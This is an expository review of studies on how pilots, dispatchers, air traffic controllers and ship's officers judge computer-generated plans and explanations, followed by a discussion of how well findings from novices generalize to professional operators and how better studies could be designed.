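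## What happened when airline, air traffic and ship's officers judged computer-made routes?

Airline pilots can use their own knowledge of weather to spot a bad suggestion, whereas students in the convoy experiments had to rely on a commander's messages. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested whether pilots do so in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Their 30 pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying and 1,800 hours in military aircraft. Each pilot spent about three hours on the study, half of it learning to use a program for rerouting a flight already in the air.

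The program showed the weather on a map and calculated the time and fuel that any route would need. Ten pilots drew the route themselves, point by point. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also suggested a route, free of turbulence and rain, as soon as each problem began. All 30 worked on the same four flights in the same order. The table gives the number of pilots in each group who chose the computer's route or, for the Oakland and Albuquerque flights, went round the storm on the same side as that route.

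| Flight | Computer's suggestion | Drawing only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Close round the north of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | North of a storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | East, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | North of a storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

On the Oakland flight, the computer clearly helped. Going south took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel because of headwinds. Three of the pilots who had to draw their own route never looked at the map of winds.

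### The route between two storms

Layton and colleagues chose the Cheyenne flight because they knew the computer would suggest a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two large thunderstorms. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are changeable, and these two could have grown together. A western route was safer, and the computer proposed one if a pilot asked for a route with light turbulence and rain instead of none. Four of the ten pilots who automatically received the eastern suggestion chose it.

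Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of those who only drew. But several rejected a western route solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for the last third of the flight. They then chose the computer's route without considering what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

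Layton and colleagues emphasise that a design can lead 40% of pilots to choose a poor plan, in this case the eastern route. However, one of the ten pilots who saw no suggestion also chose it, and an exact test comparing four in ten with one in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30. The Portland flight is better evidence that suggestions change what professionals think about. All 30 pilots went north of the storm, but most of those who drew their own route left more room in case the storm moved, while nearly everyone else took the computer's tighter route. That difference is unlikely to be chance (p < 0.004).

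Layton and colleagues trace the difference to a single fork in the route. Pilots who drew their own routes had to choose the next leg there, so they zoomed in and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine. Rover operators who added activities to a plan a few at a time would have had similar chances to notice a problem. But drawing a route doesn't guarantee that a pilot will notice a problem. The pilot who chose the eastern route without a suggestion built it one leg at a time and never compared it with a western route as a whole.

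The NASA report *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (1997), Smith, McCoy and Layton combine the pilots' and dispatchers' results. They conclude that an early recommendation can influence how professionals see the situation and compare the options, and that a poor recommendation can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

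The novices who trusted flawed plans for everyday errands showed the same weakness. Pilots with thousands of flying hours still had it, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between pilots' performance and the amount or type of their flying experience. With ten pilots per version of the program, they could have detected only a strong relationship. The pilots were also new to the program, and some looked at the forecast when they needed the current weather, apparently without realising which one was on the screen.

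### Would an explanation have helped?

The flight-planning experiments tested the effects of a recommendation and its timing. Pilots who got automatic suggestions also heard a brief reason, that the route avoided turbulence and rain. Nobody got the suggestion without the reason, so the reason's effect is unknown.

A fuller explanation of the usual kind might have made things worse. If a pilot had asked why the computer had not chosen the western route, a contrastive explanation would have been that the western route met moderate turbulence and the eastern one avoided it. That was true in the computer's model, and it was the reason several pilots gave up on the western route. To help, the explanation would have had to include the model's assumption, for example by stating that the eastern route was clear only if both storms behaved exactly as forecast. The agent in Stowers and colleagues'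 experiment reported an assumption in this way, but nobody has tried it on these pilots' problem.

The Albuquerque flight shows that an explanation cannot always settle which route is better. Going north of the storm saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel. A third of the pilots went south, which followed the usual rule of passing upwind of a thunderstorm. The rule mattered here because the storm was drifting north-east. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide who was right.

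Some airline dispatchers now have AI software that searches weather and congestion data for better routes, Karen Kwon reports in *Aerospace America*. A modern program may well handle uncertain forecasts better than the 1994 one did, but it will still have gaps, and their effects may be hard to foresee. The designers of the 1994 program predicted that people who received suggestions would think less about uncertainty, but they didn't foresee that this would affect the Portland flight, which they had designed themselves.

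### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers often have a preferred way of keeping two aircraft apart. One may usually turn the faster aircraft, while another may turn both a little. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested whether 16 professional controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of working. The researchers recorded how each controller solved a set of conflicts, then replayed some of those solutions disguised as a computer's advice. Controllers accepted matching advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster.

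TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a description of the follow-up project, reports that controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays of their own solutions (24%).

In the follow-up, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested 14 Swedish controllers to look for the reason. Nine were trainees who had just started on-the-job training, and five were qualified, with 15 months to 24 years of experience. All 14 first solved the same conflict four times. It involved two aircraft on course to cross at right angles and was hidden among other traffic.

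One possible reason was that controllers don't always solve a conflict the same way. Ten of the 14 used the same solution all four times, but only if the researchers could choose among four definitions of "the same". Six always moved the same aircraft. Eleven were consistent about whether the aircraft they moved passed behind or in front of the other, including all five qualified controllers, although those five disagreed about which was better. The three who were inconsistent were all trainees. A settled method seems to come with experience, so it is hard to study in people who have just learned the task.

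Controllers also acted differently from how they believed they did. In a conflict between two aircraft, A and B, seven of the 14 consistently sent A behind B. When asked afterwards how they would prefer to solve the conflict, none chose that solution, and four chose the opposite. This is a problem for model reconciliation, because a planner that relied on controllers' stated preferences would have tailored its explanations to a method many of them didn't use.

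Another possible reason was distrust of computers. The researchers gave the five qualified controllers advice and attributed it sometimes to a colleague and sometimes to a machine. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice, so the experiment could hardly detect a preference for either source. They did rate the supposed colleague's solutions as slightly safer and more like their own. Some admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, and one wrote that there was no reason to distrust it. This was reasonable, because the researchers had told everyone that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not always in the best way. Acceptance in such a study measures how willing controllers are to give up their own method, and can't show whether they would catch a dangerous suggestion.

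The nine trainees tried two displays that marked the headings that would lead to a conflict. One covered only the aircraft's current speed, while the other covered all speeds at once and made it easier to see which aircraft was in the way. Trainees found the fuller display more cluttered but much better for understanding why the computer had suggested a solution. They accepted 26 of 36 pieces of advice (72%), with no difference between the displays. Westin and colleagues point out that even the fuller display did not necessarily explain why the computer had chosen one solution over another, so the study tested explanation only indirectly.

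### Explanations that made disagreement visible

A larger experiment did include an explanation in words. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32. The Italians averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedes nearly 17. Each solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a program that handled routine traffic and gave advice whenever two aircraft were on course to collide.

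The advice followed the controller's own habits, the habits of the group, or a calculation that ignored both and aimed for a safe, direct route. Controllers saw it with three amounts of information:

| Level | What the controller saw |
|---|---|
| Low | A line showing the new heading |
| Medium | The line, and a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict |
| High | The line, the diagram, and a text explaining the solution, including how far apart the aircraft would pass |

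Each controller met every combination in two traffic situations, making 18 runs.

The amount of information had no significant overall effect on any measure, including acceptance, agreement, understanding and workload. One reason may be that controllers already understood the advice without the extra information. In Sweden, those who saw only the line mostly rated their understanding of their personal advice at 5 or 6 out of 6. A single turn that separates two aircraft is about as obvious to an experienced controller as a two-move plan is to someone who knows Blocksworld.

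The other reason is that an explanation can make some people agree more and others agree less, which can leave the average unchanged. Controllers differed in how much space they liked to leave between aircraft, and the text gave the exact distance the computer's advice would leave. Westin and colleagues split the controllers into a half whose usual distance was close to the computer's and a half whose usual distance was further from it. With more information, the first half tended to respond as favourably as before or more so, while the other half tended to become more critical and change the advice more. In one Italian situation, with the full explanation, the first half typically kept the computer's distance and the other half typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles.

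Some of these group differences may be due to chance. Seven measures, three levels of information and four traffic situations make 84 comparisons, and about four would be significant by chance alone. Westin and colleagues report 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction. But the pattern makes sense, and they conclude, much as Chen and colleagues did, that a good explanation won't always lead people to accept the advice. Novices have no usual distance that the explanation could contradict, so the same text would probably produce less disagreement among them and look more successful.

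Matching the advice to the controller had mixed results. In one Swedish situation, controllers agreed more with their personal advice than with the calculated advice. In one Italian situation, they agreed more with the calculated advice, and when they saw only the line, they rated it as more like their own solution. The personal advice may not have closely matched how each controller worked. Each had solved each kind of conflict only six times, too few to train a stable model, so the researchers inferred each controller's habits from patterns in the recordings. Most controllers had been inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it and how far apart they kept the two. The calculated advice also differed between the countries, leaving about 7 nautical miles between the aircraft in Italy and over 10 in Sweden.

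Westin and colleagues suggest that the next step is for a system to explain why its solution is better than the one the operator prefers. That is a contrastive explanation, and none of their experiments tested one.

Zou and Borst (2025), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, surveyed controllers and drone experts about 20 kinds of information that a system for directing drones near airports might display, but did not measure how they used it. Participants considered such information essential, above all when the automation fails. In normal operation they generally preferred information about the traffic and the proposed solution to details of the algorithm. This fits the Toulouse comparison of experts and students, where the experts preferred the plain display for live traffic.

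Scoring controllers' decisions is still difficult when good controllers disagree. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) tests AI programs in a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers, with expert instructors helping to judge the results. The same instructors and standards could also be used to judge a controller's decision to accept or reject a program's advice.

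### Ship's officers and collision avoidance

A ship's navigator usually has more time than an air traffic controller. International rules also state which vessel should give way, so an explanation can refer to a rule every navigator has learned. Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes how navigators' knowledge of these rules shaped the displays for a system that steers a ship clear of others. The researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work and developed the designs in workshops with another five.

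Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues then ran an experiment with 34 navigators, reported in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024). The navigators studied 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display gave them different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and the data it had used. This experiment comes closer to testing plan explanations than the pilots' experiment does, because it varied whether navigators saw the system's reasoning.

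Navigators had better situation awareness when the display gave them more information, and they reported no more mental workload. Complex traffic otherwise made the system's reasoning harder for them to understand, but the extra information offset this. But they took longer to work out what the system had decided and was about to do when the display included its reasons. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn designers to be careful with such displays where time is short.

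The navigators' task was to interpret the system, and people naturally answer questions about its reasoning better when the reasoning is on the screen. Someone who understands why a ship is about to turn to starboard may still fail to object to a bad turn. *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships* describes a more realistic setting, in which navigators in a full ship simulator received suggested routes on an electronic chart. The study collected their opinions afterwards on how far they could trust and interpret the suggestions, along with ideas for improving them.

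Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, found less benefit from extra information. They tested nautical students and licensed navigators, also in a simulator, using labels, diagrams and simulations of what would happen next. Participants preferred the additions that helped them look ahead, but the additions did not improve every part of their situation awareness. Madsen and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. An officer who watches a convincing preview of the computer's manoeuvre may feel less need to work out an alternative, much as the pilots who saw a finished route felt less need to zoom in on the storm.

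## Which findings carry over from novices on small tasks to operators, and how could studies do better?

A readiness to accept a plausible plan seems to carry over from crowdworkers to airline pilots. But nobody could have worked out from the crowdworkers' answers how many pilots would take a given route. How far a finding carries over depends on how much it claims:

| Claim about an explanation | On a larger task | After more practice | With trained people |
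|---|---|---|---|
| People can understand it | Only if it stays short | Yes | Usually |
| It works by a certain mechanism | If the same cause is present | Often | If they have the same gap in knowledge |
| It improves decisions by a certain amount | No | No | No |
| A certain level of detail is best | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely, and the order may reverse |

### What each claim needs

The most modest finding, that people can understand an explanation at all, probably carries over to operators. If someone who learned the rules ten minutes ago can use a list of conflicting goals, an operator who has known them for years probably can too, and should find it easier. The main reason this might not hold is that operators' tasks are larger. Size was a problem for MAPGEN's explanations once they ran to hundreds of constraints. Failures carry over less well than successes, because a novice who can't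 follow an explanation of a satellite's schedule may lack knowledge that every satellite controller has.

A claim about mechanism is about why an explanation helps, for example because it supplies a rule that the reader didn't know. Such an explanation should also help operators if they lack the rule. Researchers can use a short quiz to check whether operators know it, which takes much less work than repeating the experiment.

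But the original experiment must have isolated the mechanism, and few experiments have. For instance, Sukkerd and colleagues' comparisons of robot routes may have helped participants mainly by saving them arithmetic, which would not help operators whose software already adds up the costs. A third group of participants, shown the total cost but no alternative routes, would have tested whether seeing the trade-offs helped too.

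The size of an effect depends on how often people are right without help, how many of the plans are faulty, and how many points people lose for asking. All of these differ between an online study and a control room. The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over than its size, but even the direction can change when the planner's model is wrong and the operator is right.

Claims about the best level of detail are the least likely to carry over, partly because of the expertise reversal effect. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 60 teaching studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners who knew little did about half a standard deviation better with a lot of support than with a little, while learners who knew more did better with less. A designer who tested high-support and low-support versions only on beginners would therefore choose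 the wrong one for people who know more.

The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* points out that "expertise" in that research means knowledge of a narrow task rather than professional experience. Experienced operators may therefore need the beginner's version of an explanation in their first week with a new planner and find it tiresome by the second month.

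Familiarity with a single problem can matter in the same way. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) asked people to judge a language model's answers to hard science and mathematics problems. The model's reasoning, or a summary of it, seemed to help most when people were familiar with the problem, while arguments both for and against the answer helped most when they doubted they could solve it.

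An obvious response is to adapt explanations to the reader, but designers would then have to decide whether acceptance or understanding matters more. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) tested task-plan explanations that a language model had adapted in tone, detail and format. Some of the domain experts' acceptance scores fell after the adaptation, particularly for format, but almost all the experts rated their understanding at 4 or 5.

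### Do trained people respond differently?

Novices would be adequate stand-ins for operators if trained people usually responded to experiments as everyone else does. Some evidence from political science suggests they might. Joshua Kertzer collected experiments that researchers had run on both ordinary people and elites such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons.

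A less encouraging possible reason for this is that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group, as Guntermann and Lenz (2022) found in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*. After they removed unsuitable comparisons and merged similar ones, only 28 treatments had a significant effect on the public, and 12 of these (43%) had a significantly different effect on elites.

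The 43% is probably too high, because selecting treatments with large effects on the public also selects some whose effects looked large by chance, and those exaggerate the gap. But the warning still applies to the comparisons of air traffic controllers with students and of skilled gamers with beginners. If an explanation hardly affects anyone, finding no difference between experts and novices is weak evidence of how they would respond to one that works.

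### A sample with no experts in it

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that explanations raise novices' accuracy at judging plans from 60% to 75% but leave experts' accuracy at 85%. A researcher who has tested only novices wants to predict how explanations would affect experts in a control room.

Explanations raised the novices' accuracy by 15 percentage points, from 60% to 75%. Adding 15 points to the experts' 85% would predict a perfect score. But explanations also doubled the novices' odds of being right, from 1.5:1 to 3:1, and doubling the experts' odds would predict about 92%. Both predictions assume that the effect is the same for experts, but one measures it in percentage points and the other as a ratio of odds. Both are wrong, because the experts stay at 85%.

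The usual treatment for an unrepresentative sample is reweighting, which means counting some participants more heavily so that the sample resembles the people of interest. Suppose half of the novices know a little about the work and gain 10 points from explanations, while the other half know nothing and gain 20. The researcher might reasonably give more weight to those who know a little. If their share of the total weight is $w$, the estimated gain is

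$$10w + 20(1-w),$$

which can't fall below 10 for any $w$ between 0 and 1. The experts' gain of 0 is out of reach. Collecting the novices' ages, education and computer skills would give the researcher more ways to choose the weights, but every result would still be an average of novices.

The researcher could also extend the trend from novices to experts. Suppose the novices who know nothing score 2 out of 20 on a test of the work, and those who know a little score 6. A straight line through their gains from explanations reaches zero at a score of 10 and predicts that explanations will make experts, who score 20, 25 points worse. The researcher can't tell from the novices' data where the line should bend.

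In *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021), Degtiar and Rose say that for a study's findings to carry over to a population, every kind of person in that population whose response might differ must have some chance of being in the study. Huang explains in *Overlap Violations in External Validity* (2024) that when a study doesn't meet this requirement, neither later adjustment nor more data about the participants can fix the problem.

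Huang's example is an experiment with cash grants for young adults in northern Uganda. People who received a grant did 337 more hours of vocational training than those who didn't. Reweighting the sample by traits such as age, gender and education to resemble the rest of the region cuts the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so no reweighting of the data can show what a grant would do for someone without the initiative to apply.

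The resulting error depends on what share of people the study leaves out and how differently they respond. In the invented example, if 40% of a workforce are experts and the rest respond like novices, the true average gain is 9 points, so the novices' figure of 15 is 6 points too high. This error is the experts' share, 0.4, multiplied by the 15-point difference in gains between the two groups. In a control room with only experts, the error is the full 15 points. A researcher who has never tested an expert can't calculate the error, even knowing the experts' share, because the difference in gains is unknown.

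Most statistical methods for generalizing study results deal only with differences between people. Degtiar and Rose also list differences in setting, treatment, and the outcome measured. In studies of plan explanations, the treatment is the explanation itself, and it changes too, since a novice might read a sentence about three blocks while an operator might read a page about a rover's battery.

Testing more people in the same setting doesn't help with these differences. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows why with trials of small loans in six countries, which it uses to predict the effect of such loans in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis includes nine terms for differences between countries. Adding borrowers in each country would make that country's result more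 precise but wouldn't add a comparison.

Suppose the novices in the invented example judged plans for a toy domain and the experts judged plans from a real planner. The accuracy gain from explanations was 15 points for the novices and 0 for the experts, but the difference could come from the task, the people or both. If the two effects add up and neither can change the gain by more than 20 points, explanations could lower experts' accuracy on the toy domain by as much as 5 points or raise it by as much as 20. Testing a few dozen experts on the toy domain would narrow that range, but testing another thousand crowdworkers would not.

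### Experts in small numbers

Studies of experts have the right people but too few of them. Even a large study by the standards of this field, with 50 professionals in each of two groups, can reliably detect only fairly large effects. The smallest difference it has an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{50}} \approx 0.56$$

standard deviations. If people's accuracy typically varies by 15 points, that is a difference of more than 8 points.

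A study needs more participants when each person judges only one plan. Detecting the hypothetical rise from 60% to 75% would take about 150 novices in each group. Showing that experts gain less than novices would take about 240 people in each of four groups, including 480 experts in total.

Small studies are especially weak evidence that something doesn't happen. Suppose researchers plant a fault in a plan, and a persuasive explanation misleads none of six professionals. If the true rate of being misled were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^6$. That chance falls to 5% when $p$ is 39%, which gives an upper limit for the true rate. With four people, as many as Castano and colleagues' first simulation had from outside the research team, the limit rises to 53%.

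These limits are upper bounds, not best guesses, and the true rate could be close to zero. But to be confident that the rate is below 10%, a mission would need to test 29 people and find that none were misled. Those people would also have to be typical of its staff, and volunteers may not be.

A larger sample does not reduce the bias that arises when people test tools they built themselves. Builders know which problems suit the tool and may choose those without noticing, which can inflate the results even if the scoring is honest. Suppose a tool's explanations expose faulty time limits but not missing rules. If faulty time limits make up eight of the ten faults in the builders' test but only two in ten at work, the tool could help people catch 80% of the faults in the test but only 20% at work.

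The tool's builders might also sit beside the participants, answer their questions and interpret their vaguer comments. Somebody else can easily choose the faults and keep the list until the scoring is over. The builders can still do the earlier testing, where knowing the tool well helps them see why someone got stuck.

### What better studies would cost

No single remedy deals with the task, the time and the people at once.

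| Remedy | Main cost | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems that ordinary people know well | Modelling the real rules | Participants who don't know the problem | Low stakes, and usually small plans |
| Repeated sessions | Pay, and people who drop out | First impressions | Participants who don't do the work for a living |
| Trained students | Days or weeks of teaching | Ignorance of the rules and the tool | Lack of experience on the job |
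| Professionals who work both with and without explanations | Professionals' time | Samples that are too small | Lessons that carry over between the two conditions |
| Planted errors in rehearsals | Staff time and careful safeguards | Faults too rare to study | Staff who know they are in a rehearsal |
| Logs from deployments | Access to the data | Artificial tasks and short sessions | No fair comparison, unless chance decides who gets explanations |

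### Problems that people already know

In *RADAR*, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020) designed a planning assistant for fire chiefs. Fire chiefs were hard to recruit, so the researchers built a similar system, iPass, for a problem that students know. Graduate students at Arizona State University have to file a plan of study listing their courses and examining committee. In the experiment, a plan needed 30 credits, three courses in the student's specialisation, a committee chair from the same area and a defence in the last semester.

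Fifty-six students each made two plans for imaginary students, with 20 minutes for each, and earned $15 for the hour. Everyone could check whether a plan was valid. One group could also ask which rule the plan broke, another could ask the program to complete the plan and explain its additions, and a third could do both. Each group had 13 to 15 people.

Students with all the aids finished significantly faster than those who could only check whether a plan was valid. Neither the messages about broken rules nor the suggestions made a significant difference alone. Students with suggestions asked for about four each, then deleted many of the courses the program had added. Grover and colleagues take this as a sign that the planner was missing preferences nobody had specified, a problem that rover operators also had with MAPGEN.

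The experiment shows very little about the explanations because students hardly opened them, averaging 0.14 times per person in the group with suggestions alone and 0.91 in the group with everything. The messages about broken rules may have been more useful to someone with 20 minutes to produce a valid plan. In their comments, students tended to prefer these messages to the suggestions because they pointed to a specific mistake.

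Grover and colleagues describe the students as experts in planning their studies, but only 18 of the 56 had ever filed a plan. These 18 were not significantly faster than the rest, and in the group with suggestions alone they were slower. Grover and colleagues suspect that experienced students wasted time on plans that followed the rules they remembered, because the experiment's rules differed considerably from the university's. This difference removed much of the advantage of using a familiar problem. The family errands that Eifler and colleagues used are also familiar, but few parents have had to assign each errand a fixed number of points.

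The idea is still good and inexpensive to carry out. A better version would use the university's real rules and compare students who have filed a plan with students who haven't. It could also include the staff who approve these plans. Researchers should still tell participants beforehand that they will have to explain their plans, as the experiment did, because this is an easy way to imitate some of the pressure of an approval meeting.

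### Longer studies and trained students

Repeated sessions are the simplest way to find out whether people keep reading explanations after the novelty wears off. Dropout is an easily overlooked drawback. If 10% of people leave after each session, a study that starts with 100 has 73 in the fourth. Those who stay may be the ones who like the tool, so researchers should pay most of the fee at the end and report the results of those who left.

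Training students takes longer, but it can separate knowledge of the planner from knowledge of the work, which professionals usually acquire together. Researchers could teach everyone the rules of a realistic domain and give only half of them ten hours' practice with the planner, about as much training as Perseverance's staff received. If the practised half needed fewer explanations, experience with the planner would be the reason. However, the students would know only what they were taught about the work, and much of an operator's value comes from knowledge that isn't in the manuals.

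### Making the most of scarce professionals

A professional who judges some plans with explanations and others without serves as their own control. This removes differences in general ability from the comparison, because a good dispatcher is good in both conditions. If a person's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of $r$, the number of people needed to detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations is roughly

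$$\frac{2(1-r)(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}.$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $d = 0.56$, that is 25 people instead of 100 in two separate groups.

The saving has limits. *A Retrieval-Augmented Automated Stakeholder for Requirements Elicitation Education* (2026) used this design with 19 software engineering students and still warns that such a small sample may give unstable results. Another problem is that people can't forget a rule they have just learned from an explanation. If a dispatcher sees the explanations first, some of the benefit will carry over to the condition without explanations, making the explanations look less useful. Researchers can reduce this problem by using different facts in each plan and varying the order, but a general habit, such as checking opening times, will still carry over.

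### Planted errors

Rehearsals let researchers see how professionals handle a faulty plan. When Perseverance's staff rehearsed with the replica rover, for example, a wrong heating time in a plan could have done little harm. Staff should know in advance that some plans will contain deliberate errors, and somebody must make sure none of these plans can reach the real vehicle. The warning will make people more alert than usual, so the share of errors they catch is probably an upper limit on what they would catch at work.

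A team that makes one decision a day gives researchers about ten decisions to study in two weeks, whatever its size. That is too few to measure an effect of explanations, but enough to reveal a serious misunderstanding.

Researchers should score sound and faulty plans separately, and Palod and colleagues show why. They had 25 participants in each of five groups, and half of the answers each person judged were wrong. Overall accuracy was 54% among people who saw no explanation and 58% among those who read an argument for the model's answer. The argument raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%, and the study's figures imply that acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from about 53% to 58%. The rise for wrong answers could easily be chance in groups this small, but even a large rise would not have been visible in the overall figure.

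Their choice of participants is less suitable for studying operators. They recruited people who knew enough science to follow an explanation but not enough to check the answer, so that the explanation would matter. Operators can often check part of a plan themselves, and a good explanation should show them which part to check.

### Logs from deployments

Logs can record how operators behave over months, including whether they open an explanation and what they change afterwards. Comparing plans where someone opened an explanation with plans where nobody did would be misleading, because operators probably ask for explanations when a plan looks odd. The explained plans would then turn out worse even if every explanation helped.

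A company could get a fairer comparison by introducing the tool's explanations in stages. With 12 offices, it could switch them on in two more offices each month, in random order, and compare offices that have them with offices still waiting. This costs little more than introducing them everywhere at once. The company would still need an independent record of which plans were bad, such as a log of late deliveries.

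Where random assignment is impossible, operators' logs may still be more informative than a controlled experiment on novices. Degtiar and Rose note that an unrepresentative trial can produce a larger error than an observational study, in which researchers don't control who gets the treatment.

### A feasible study

Delivery dispatchers are a good group to start with because they are far more numerous than rover operators, and several experiments with novices have already used delivery problems. A study could include 40 dispatchers from several companies, each with at least two years' experience, and 40 students with two hours' training in the rules and the tool.

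All 80 people would take the same test of delivery knowledge at the start. *I don't know anything about laptops!* (2026) divided people into novices and experts by self-report, and recommends adding objective tests and treating knowledge as a scale rather than two categories. A scale would show whether the benefit of explanations fades gradually as people know more or stops at a certain level of knowledge.

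Each person would attend four weekly sessions of about an hour and judge eight plans in each. A plan would cover a morning's work for six vans, with delivery times, drivers' hours and some refrigerated goods. Participants would also get notes from customers and drivers, which the planner had not used. They could approve each plan, or reject it and say what was wrong. For half the plans, chosen at random, they could ask why a delivery was scheduled for a particular time and see the facts behind the answer.

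Two of the eight plans in each session would be faulty. In one, the planner would have a fact wrong that the explanation mentions, such as a shop's opening time. In the other, it would lack a fact that no explanation would mention, such as that a bridge is too low for the van. The notes would contain the right information in both cases. People who had not built the planner would write a pool of several dozen faulty plans, and each participant would get a random selection. Otherwise the result might depend on eight particular faults, and recruiting more dispatchers wouldn't fix that.

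The main measures would be the share of faulty plans that participants rejected for the right reason, the share of sound plans they rejected, and the time they took. The analysis would include participants who never opened an explanation. In the last session, each participant would also answer a colleague's written questions about a plan the participant had approved. A dispatcher who didn't know which participants had seen explanations would mark the answers.

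Suppose the benefit of explanations varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 32 judgements per person, the study would then have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 11 points between the dispatchers' gain in overall accuracy and the students'. The gap in the invented example is 15 points, so the study could detect it with 40 experts instead of 480. It would be less sensitive to changes in how many faulty plans people catch, because there are fewer faulty plans to judge. If dispatchers caught about half of them without explanations, the study could detect a change of about 16 points, or 23 points for one kind of fault alone. At an assumed fee of £50 an hour, the dispatchers would cost £8,000.

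Explanations should help people catch a wrong opening time, because they show the planner's mistake on screen next to notes that contradict it. But they might make people less likely to notice the low bridge, since someone who has just read a good reason for a route may not think to check the road.
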